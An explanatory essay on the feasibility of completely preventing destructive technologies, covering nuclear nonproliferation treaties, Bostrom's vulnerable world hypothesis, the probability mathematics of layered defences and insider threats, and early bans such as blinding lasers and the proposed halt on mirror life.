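# Can a Destructive Technology Be Completely Prevented? The Feasibility and Cost of Nonproliferation

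## What it means to prevent a technology completely

Nonproliferation is the attempt to limit who holds a destructive technology. A destructive technology is one that lets its holder cause mass death or damage, even if it also has peaceful uses. The term comes from nuclear policy. Since the 1960s governments have used treaties, trade restrictions, inspections and threats to limit who has nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons outright. Some people now want similar limits on advanced AI, such as licences for the companies that build it and export controls on the chips it runs on. The nuclear effort has partly worked. Nine states have the bomb, but as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. It is harder to say whether prevention could ever be complete, partly because people mean different things by complete prevention.

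### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which prevention looks close to hopeless once somebody discovers how to build the weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would have been enough to destroy a city.

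The government could try secrecy. But Szilard would have to get other physicists to stop working towards the same idea, and he could hardly persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the idea further. The government could then ban nuclear physics outside guarded state laboratories, but it would have to close every university physics department without giving a public reason. Some of the expelled researchers would guess the secret, and one might publish it to oppose the ban or to impress colleagues. Foreign scientists would discover it on their own anyway.

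The government could also try to eliminate the materials needed to build the weapon, though Bostrom thinks the political will for this would probably come only after a few cities had been destroyed. It could not eliminate metal without more or less giving up civilization. It could shut glass factories and confiscate window panes and batteries, but broken glass would lie around for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Enforcement would take informant networks, frequent raids on homes and harsh penalties for possession, perhaps including execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. Even then, later generations could rediscover how.

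The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the energy in a nuclear bomb is cheap. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs roughly $50,000. One large American bomb, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including development. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in the same dollars. The obstacle was the material, which is hard to obtain because of physics rather than anyone's design. Nielsen also doubts that any easy route to mass destruction would already have been found by accident, since chance explores the possibilities very slowly, while people who understand the science can search deliberately. He does not say that an easy route to nuclear weapons is likely.

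### How a nonproliferation regime works

Governments trying to control actual nuclear weapons can guard a scarce material. This material is a chokepoint, meaning an ingredient, machine or skill that every route to the technology needs and that few suppliers control. Nielsen retells a conversation in which the weapon designer Ted Taylor explained that a crude bomb takes plutonium oxide, high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium oxide, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends heavily on that difficulty.

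Chokepoints are usually dual use, meaning that they have both peaceful and destructive uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. DNA synthesis machines serve medical research but could also help someone build a pathogen. Banning such equipment would take it away from its peaceful users too, so most controls try to allow the peaceful uses and block the destructive ones.

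A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, export controls, inspections and penalties that together limit who may hold a technology. Its working parts are these:

- Early bans, in which governments renounce a weapon, or scientists leave a line of research alone, before anyone has built the thing.
- Denial of materials, in which governments guard or remove existing stocks and impose export controls, laws that forbid firms to sell listed goods abroad without a licence.
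- Persuasion, in which allies offer protection and suppliers offer peaceful technology, so that a state has less reason to want the weapon.
- Detection, which in the nuclear case relies on intelligence services and on safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- Enforcement, in which other states punish a violator, with measures that run from trade sanctions up to preventive war, an attack meant to stop a state from acquiring a capability it does not yet have.
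- Policing, in which domestic authorities look for the small groups and individuals who sign no treaties.

Three treaties provide most of the legal basis for this. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It is a bargain between unequal parties. As the Russian magazine Profil summarises it in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, the treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, and the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear energy under IAEA inspection. The members also undertake to pursue disarmament. A state can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has done so, in 2003.

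The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Both treaties ban the weapons for every member, with no privileged group of states allowed to keep them. An international organisation in The Hague inspects chemical plants to check compliance, but the biological treaty has no inspectorate.

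The nuclear treaty is under some strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed text, as those in 2015 and 2022 had. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Iran's parliament had said in March that it was urgently considering withdrawal, according to *Iran may withdraw from Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report. The treaty remains in force, but experts cited in AFP's account, published by Geo News as *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), thought its legitimacy had suffered.

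### Four different goals

People who disagree about whether governments can stop a technology may have different outcomes in mind. There are at least four such outcomes, and a regime can achieve one while failing badly at another.

The most ambitious form of prevention is to ensure that nobody ever invents the technology. Complete success would require that no laboratory in any country ever make the discovery. Szilard tried a small version of this when he asked fellow physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions. But fear of a German bomb soon led him and Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, and the American government, with further prodding from the British, set out to build the weapon.

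A regime may instead accept that the technology exists and try to keep it from everyone outside a permitted list. It succeeds only if no forbidden actor ever acquires the technology. By that standard, nuclear nonproliferation has failed with states. Besides the five recognised powers, four states have the bomb: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, and North Korea, which left it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine together held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. Nonproliferation has so far succeeded with non-state groups, none of which seems ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon, as Bostrom notes.

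Non-use is a different aim again. It allows any number of owners, provided that none of them ever detonates a weapon in an attack. Nobody has done so since the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, even though the number of owners has grown from one to nine and the American and Soviet arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads at their peak in 1986. After eighty-one years this success is still provisional, because the weapons still exist.

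Another goal is only to delay the technology. Complete success is then hard to define without naming a date or an event to wait for. Bostrom suggests that protective technologies should come before the destructive ones they guard against or, failing that, as soon after them as possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Bostrom cites a historical estimate that it would have needed another year or two without the spies. Perfect secrecy could therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by roughly that long, and the value of the delay would have depended on how people used the time.

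In the strict sense, complete prevention means that no forbidden actor ever obtains or uses the technology. Partial prevention means that some forbidden actors still obtain it, but fewer of them do or they do so later. Neither definition covers use by permitted owners, who could still fire a weapon that a regime had kept from everyone else.

### States, groups and individuals

The forbidden actors also differ, and a measure that restrains one kind may do nothing to another.

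A state has territory, trade and leaders who generally want to survive, so other states can threaten it, pay it or bargain with it. There are few enough states that changing the outlook of one or two can matter a lot. Bostrom says a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But outsiders can't easily make it physically impossible for a determined government to get the technology, because it has the money and land to build its own plants.

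An organised group such as a terrorist network is in nearly the opposite position to a state. It has signed no treaties, and it may have no territory to bomb or exports to sanction, but it can't build an enrichment industry. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison stresses that producing new bomb material takes large, expensive and visible facilities. A group therefore has to steal or buy existing material, and good locks can stop it, though they would only slow a state. A group also has to recruit, train and coordinate people. In a later article with the same title, Allison (2018) judges that organisational capability has been terrorists' main weakness. Lack of motive is a less dependable barrier. Both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

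A lone individual has the fewest resources but also leaves the fewest traces and has no accomplices who might talk. Such people hardly matter for today's nuclear weapons, but they would be most of the problem with easy nukes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly hurt them, and even the certainty of being caught would not deter them.

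Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause a catastrophe, would cut the risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require for a catastrophe; it might be thousands, or one. Halving their number prevents the catastrophe only if the number required falls between the old number and the new one. If the plausible requirements are spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, the chance of this is 5 to 10 percent, because a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten.

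The same technology can also become available to more kinds of actors over time. A new biological technique might at first need specialist equipment and training, and during that time careful screening of laboratory staff could keep it from destructive people. Once an average person can use the technique, that screening no longer covers everyone who could use it destructively.

### The vulnerable world and the positions people take

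Bostrom's general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that if technological development continues, people will at some point reach capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization gets sufficiently far out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By this he means a world in which three things hold:

- States can't watch closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
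- No reliable mechanism settles coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade.

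The more damage a technology can do, the harder it can be to make and still leave the world vulnerable. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would last only a few years. States can make the world vulnerable too. If a new weapon let the side that struck first escape retaliation, governments with ordinary motives would have reason to use it.

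He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as limited as they are now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with many positions in between.

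Writers disagree about what this means for policy. Bostrom argues that some technologies would be survivable only with near-perfect preventive policing based on surveillance of everyone, with strong global governance, or with both. He leaves open whether the dangers of such powers would outweigh the protection. Allison is more hopeful about nuclear weapons. In 2004 he thought nuclear terrorism was inevitable if governments stayed on their current course, but he also called it preventable, because "without fissile material, there can be no nuclear explosion", and governments can lock up fissile material.

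The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this carries over to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost of building them keeps falling. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and they see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium. They would focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it.

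## How reliable a perfect defence would have to be

Complete prevention means that no attempt ever succeeds, so a defence can have an excellent record and still fall short. Suppose a police force has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt to acquire a weapon. Over a hundred attempts, it will probably miss at least one.

Let s be the interception rate, the share of attempts that a defence stops. Assume for now that every attempt has the same chance of getting through and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. The defence stops the first attempt with probability s, the first two with probability s × s, and all of n attempts with probability

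sⁿ

With s = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The table shows the chance of no success for some other values of s and n.

| Interception rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

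For a defence to have a 95 percent chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts, its interception rate must be the thousandth root of 0.95, which means it can miss only about one attempt in 19,500. For ten times as many attempts, the miss rate must be about ten times lower.

Missile defence planners have the same problem, and *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) applies the same formula to warheads. The American goal at the time was 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack. For 20 warheads, Wilkening takes this to mean a 95 percent chance that no more than one gets through. The chance that none gets through is then only about two in three. He also considers a defence with an even chance of stopping every missile in an enemy's arsenal. Against 100 missiles, it would need about a 99.3 percent chance of destroying each one.

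A ban with no end date is harder still, because sⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows for any s below 1. If the chance of a success is 1 percent every year, the chance of a century without one is about 37 percent, and of a thousand years, negligible. Prevention could last indefinitely only if the yearly chance of a success kept falling fast enough. If it started at 1 percent and fell steadily, halving every decade, the chance of never having a success would be about 86 percent.

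### Layers and what they have in common

The usual way to get a very high interception rate is to put several defences one behind another, such as a fence, a guard post and a vault. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attempts and fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Together they are as reliable as a single defence that stops 99.9 percent of attempts.

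This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a single event can defeat several at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of such an event defeating all the layers, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of getting through is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 percent. That is about eleven times the earlier figure. Over 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 90 percent to 33 percent. Adding a fourth and a fifth layer would reduce the chance of getting through on each attempt only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent, because the extra layers don't stop the common-cause failure.

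In missile defence, the common cause of failure is often the radar. If it fails to pick out a warhead, nobody fires at it. Wilkening calculates that to stop all ten warheads in an attack with 80 percent probability, a defence must detect and track each one with at least 97.8 percent probability, and extra interceptors cannot make up for a lower figure. Two independent layers that each destroy 97 percent of warheads could in principle stop all of 100 warheads with a probability of about 90 percent. But this assumes that almost nothing defeats both layers together, and he notes that there are few ways to test that under realistic wartime conditions.

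*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to estimate what share of component failures came from a cause that also affected other components of the same kind. Its suggested figures run from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. The 1 percent in the example above is a tenth of each layer's failures, which is slightly below the bottom of the study's range. The comparison is loose, because two valves of the same type share more causes of failure than a fence and a vault do.

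A bribed insider is probably the most obvious example of a single cause that can defeat several defences at once. One guard might be able to open a gate, switch off an alarm and send colleagues to the wrong building. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Insiders can also act under threat. In 2004, a vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them remove £26 million. The two-person rule gave no protection because the thieves used the same threat against both managers.

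A shared supplier can do similar damage unintentionally. If one company makes the sensors for every layer, a single manufacturing fault may disable all of them. Hauge and colleagues' checklists of causes include component specification and manufacturing, along with corrosion, poor procedures and gaps in training.

Several layers of defence may also rest on the same wrong assumption. When Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, received death threats in 1984, her security chief reorganised her protection against an attack from outside, but two of her own guards killed her. In the 1991 Gulf War, badly designed Iraqi missiles swerved and shed fragments, which confused the American Patriot defences. Wilkening puts the chance that one Patriot interceptor destroyed its target at 9 to 25 percent, possibly lower, far below the original estimates. Four independent shots destroy a missile about 68 percent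 of the time if each has a 25 percent chance, and 99.8 percent of the time if each has the 80 percent chance that the designers of later interceptors hoped for. A planner who wrongly assumed the higher figure would overestimate every battery in the country.

The formula sⁿ also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't hold when their outcomes share a cause. Suppose a defence has a 1 percent chance of resting on a complete mistake, in which case it stops nothing, and is otherwise perfect. Its average interception rate is 99 percent, and its chance of stopping 100 attempts in a row is also 99 percent, compared with 37 percent if the attempts were independent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, all 100 attempts succeed. For a given average interception rate, a shared weakness therefore makes a clean record more likely but a failure much worse.

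Sagan warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. Each additional guard is another possible traitor, and guards may make less effort when they expect colleagues to do the job. In his example of reduced effort, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection.

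*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepts the warning but doubts the numbers. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95, the force soon becomes almost 100 percent effective. A larger force can also cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the fight, but one among twenty probably couldn't. There is no public data on how much each added guard changes the others' effectiveness, so Bunn recommends measuring it in mock attacks.

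### Finding the flaw the attacker has found

Even without a common cause, a defence may have too many weaknesses for anyone to find them all. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrates this with two invented characters. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian has to find the flaws in its software before Paddy does. The software has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes an average of a billion hours of testing. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and several testing laboratories, so he can test for 10 million hours a year. After a year, Anderson writes, Brian has found 100,000 bugs, but the chance that he has found Paddy's is only 10 percent.

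Anderson's figures are not quite consistent. Ten million hours is 1 percent of a billion, so Brian should find about 1 percent of the bugs, or 10,000, and have a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. He would need to do 100 million hours of testing a year to get Anderson's results. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because it lowers Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug even though he does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy.

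If a given bug takes M hours to find on average, the chance of finding it within T hours is 1 − e^(−T/M), where e is about 2.718. Even if he searches for 100 million hours a year, Brian has only a 63 percent chance of finding any particular bug within ten years. By then Paddy has found about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found all ten of them is about 1 percent.

Anderson considered three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy could offset that by recruiting 100 helpers. A single fix might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) might do for one common kind of memory error. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough to check completely, though he thought software companies had commercial reasons not to. Guarding a chokepoint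 resembles the last two remedies, because a government that controls all the plutonium doesn't need to know every bomb design.

The example assumes that testers search at random and so find different bugs. If attackers and defenders tend to look in the same places, Brian does better than the formula implies. Researchers later disagreed about how much it helps to fix bugs one at a time. According to Anderson and Schneier's *Economics of Information Security* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that large products contain so many security bugs that removing one makes little difference, and another article in the same journal issue took the opposing view.

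### Everyone has to hold the line

Brian is at least a single defender with a single budget. A worldwide ban needs the efforts of many governments, and the result depends on how those efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared different ways in which individual contributions can add up to a shared benefit. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to security, using a city's defensive wall as an illustration:

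- Under total effort, the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, which is the sum of all the builders' work.
- Under weakest link, it depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point.
- Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

A worldwide ban is mostly weakest-link protection, meaning that the country with the weakest controls limits how well the ban works. Someone who can't build the weapon in a strict country can move to a lax one, or buy or steal what they need there. Extra inspectors in the strict country don't secure an unguarded laboratory abroad. A country with no relevant materials or expertise may not be a link at all, because a forbidden actor could get nothing useful there. Intelligence is closer to best-shot protection, which depends on the most successful single effort, since one agency that discovers a plot can warn everybody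 else.

In Varian's model, each party gets a benefit v if the system works and pays a cost c for each unit of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the party that does least, so reliability depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose that with x units of effort the chance of failure is e^(−x). A self-interested party then stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v. A country that values success at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort would accept a 1 percent chance of failure, while one that values it at 10 times the cost would accept 10 percent. Together, they would face a 10 percent chance of failure under the weakest-link rule and a 1 percent chance under the total-effort rule, where the first country makes all the effort.

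Varian finds that when parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a party for whom effort is very expensive. A ban that needs nearly every country to comply is close to a weakest-link system, so having more countries would tend to make it less reliable.

One advantage of weakest-link protection is that someone responsible for one link of a chain can't leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that the tendency to contribute too little is therefore milder under this rule, and that it is worse under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with human subjects in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it. But this advantage doesn't help with a country that sees little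 benefit in the ban.

Varian considers legal liability for such cases. Making a party pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right effort when security depends on the weakest link. A negligence rule can, if a court sets a standard of care and charges only those who fall below it. The international equivalent would be a common minimum standard for guarding laboratories, with a penalty for falling short. Countries that care more about the ban could also pay for guards in countries that care less.

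The same problem arises when a single government has many places to defend. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a fight in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has the advantage on each one. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes makes no effort at all.

### The attacker's chain of steps

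Within a single attempt, though, the attacker is often the one who needs a perfect record. A group that wants a nuclear bomb has to recruit people it can trust, obtain the material, move it without anyone noticing, build a working device and deliver it. A defender who reliably blocks any one of these steps stops the attempt. If an attempt has m steps and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of getting through each, given success so far, the whole attempt succeeds with probability

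p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

An attacker who must get through ten layers of defence, with a 50 percent chance at each, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through them all. A defender can therefore achieve a high interception rate with mediocre obstacles if there are enough of them.

Combining this with the first formula gives the chance that n independent attempts all fail:

(1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)ⁿ

In the ten-step example, the chance that every attempt fails is 91 percent over 100 attempts, 38 percent over 1,000, and less than 0.01 percent over 10,000. A long chain of steps therefore protects well against a few attempts, but if the chain can be completed at all, someone will almost certainly complete it given enough attempts.

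The number of attempts partly depends on the defence. Varian adds an attacker to his model and compares the two sides' ratios of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker from trying. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying anyway. So a strong defence can reduce n as well as raise s, at least against people who weigh costs. It would do less against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whom punishment doesn't deter.

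The number of routes matters in a similar way. If there are 20 separate routes to a weapon and the defender has a 95 percent chance of closing each, the chance of closing all of them is 36 percent. A chokepoint that all 20 routes pass through is valuable because the defender can concentrate on it.

The number of tries an attacker needs also depends on what happens after a failed step. If guards notice every failure and the attacker has to start again from the beginning, completing ten steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, takes an average of 2,046 tries at individual steps. If nobody notices and the attacker can repeat each step until it works, the average is only 20. Undetected failures therefore remove most of the protection that a long chain gives, and locks and seals are not enough if nobody can tell when someone has tampered with them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types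 of tamper-indicating seal in which the testers defeated every one in a way that standard inspections would have missed. This took about five minutes on average, with materials available from any hardware store.

Attackers can learn from failed attempts, including other people's. If a failed attempt reveals which guard is careless or which method doesn't work, p rises for the next one, and the attempts are no longer independent. Defenders learn too, but only from the attempts they see. *Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments* lists other advantages of being the attacker, such as choosing when, where and how to attack and having time to prepare. It also argues that defence in depth cancels much of the attacker's advantage.

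Finally, success at different steps of an attack can have a shared cause, just as failures of different layers of defence can. A skilled and well-funded group is likely to do well at every step. If one group in a hundred has a 90 percent chance at each of ten steps, that group succeeds about 35 percent of the time. This adds 0.35 percentage points to the average chance of success per attempt across all hundred groups. That is more than three times the total chance if every group had a 50 percent chance at each step, which would be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent.

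### Planning for some failures

Bunn describes how regulators set a "design basis threat" for nuclear sites, which is the number and capabilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat with high reliability. Sites aren't expected to defeat every conceivable attack. American nuclear weapons facilities must withstand a larger attack than commercial power stations, and some lower-risk sites have no set threat. The choice of threat is political because it balances the operators' costs against the risk society accepts from larger attacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators raised the standard for power stations. The new standard was secret, but the force it required them to defeat was reportedly far smaller than the four teams of four or five people who carried out those attacks.

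To meet the standard, a site has to detect attackers, delay them and defeat them. Delay helps little if nobody has noticed the intrusion, and even excellent guards can't help if they arrive after the thieves have left. Operators plan their defences using computer models of small battles, and stage mock attacks with non-lethal weapons. The guards know when a test is taking place, so they do somewhat better than they would in a real attack, but Bunn says the tests have been very valuable in finding weaknesses. He also stresses that security is harder to engineer than ordinary safety, because an attacker can look for a method the designers never thought of.

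If the defence is allowed to fail occasionally, somebody may eventually get through, so the plan also has to cover what happens afterwards. Thieves who steal uranium still have several steps to complete before they have a bomb. If the site's staff notice the loss within hours, the police can start looking for the material before the thieves finish those steps, but if nobody notices until the next annual inventory, the thieves may have had a year to work on them.

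## Stopping a technology before it exists

Planning for failure helps only if people can still respond usefully afterwards, and nobody could remove a bacterium that had spread through the world's soils. For such dangers, some people favour relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology at all. If nobody develops it, there is no weapon to steal or working design to copy, so no defence has to stop a thousand attempts in a row.

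The basic reason for acting early, as Bostrom puts it, is that people can't un-invent things. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) makes a similar point about weapons that choose their own targets. Once these weapons have spread, governments would have to destroy existing stocks and stop people from using what they know, which may be much harder than keeping people from getting the technology in the first place. People who call for a halt to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, likewise want to relinquish a technology before it exists.

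### General halts and narrow halts

Bostrom sees almost no hope in relinquishing technology in general. He defines technology broadly, to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines, so a complete halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity, which he thinks is hardly realistic. It would result in permanent stagnation, which he counts, along with human extinction, as an existential catastrophe. A general halt would also stop work on vaccines and detectors while leaving existing weapons in place.

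Bostrom is more favourable to giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, which uses finely tuned lasers to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need from the rest. If it worked well, a state could enrich uranium in a smaller plant with less energy, which would weaken one of the main barriers to nuclear weapons. The benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear power, and Bostrom doesn't see how that could make up for the risk. He would prefer enrichment to be harder and more expensive than it is now.

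Governments and researchers can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. They would slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and speed up technologies that reduce that risk. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation or biological weapons, and to think twice before speeding up enabling tools such as DNA synthesis machines. He would put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

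Protection can be made to arrive before a dangerous technology without stopping that technology for good. Suppose that amateurs will be able to make a dangerous virus in 20 years, and that a vaccine system fast enough to contain it will arrive in 30. That leaves ten years of exposure. Delaying the virus by five years and bringing the vaccine system forward by five would close the gap. But if the vaccine system were 200 years away, the same effort would only cut the exposure from 180 years to 170. Bostrom accepts that changing the order is not enough on its own where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where the attacker keeps the advantage even once both technologies are mature.

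Stopping a technology before it exists also takes foresight, because nobody can know which research to slow unless researchers get some clues about what it will lead to. Work on one technology, such as DNA synthesis, often advances others.

### Blinding lasers

Blinding laser weapons are often cited as a successful early ban. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a similar beam could destroy a soldier's retina from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held expert meetings on it. By 1995 the United States was developing portable lasers that could damage eyes as well as optical sights, and a Chinese company was offering one for export.

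In October 1995, states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also restricts booby traps, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* mentions. The protocol forbids members to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to transfer them to anyone. It doesn't forbid developing or keeping them. It also exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment.

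Armies therefore gave up rather little. They kept rangefinders, bomb guidance, and dazzlers that temporarily overwhelm the eye, and they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy in 1995 and cancelled a leading portable system.

Violations would be hard to detect in advance, because whether a laser is permitted depends largely on what its designers intended. Use would be easier to detect, since military doctors would see soldiers with burned retinas. Nobody has documented widespread use in the three decades since the ban, although lasers have become cheaper and more powerful.

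### Mirror life

Mirror life is a purer case, because nobody has made any. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, which breaks down slowly in the body and may be useful in drugs. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such opposite-form molecules and could reproduce.

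In December 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a group of prominent scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. Such bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Several of the scientists had regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, but the group argued that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive outside the laboratory. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

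The danger is uncertain because there is no mirror organism to test. British scientific advisers pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language site KZ24 News. The article also describes a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board that the consequences could be catastrophic in some scenarios.

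The 2024 group argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence of safety appears. Scientists have since discussed the question at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes a June 2026 article by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who conclude that mirror organisms fail a test the two had designed for risky experiments on viruses, because even a remote chance of an existential accident has to be taken into account.

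In July 2026 the American research institute RAND published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere. For mirror life, RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear. Containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, and there are few reliable warning signs before it, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND expects that some scientists may try anyway, because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk or want a weapon. It advises against secrecy, because the materials and skills exist in many countries, and against a plan made only with allies, because that could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. It wants the United States to approach China early.

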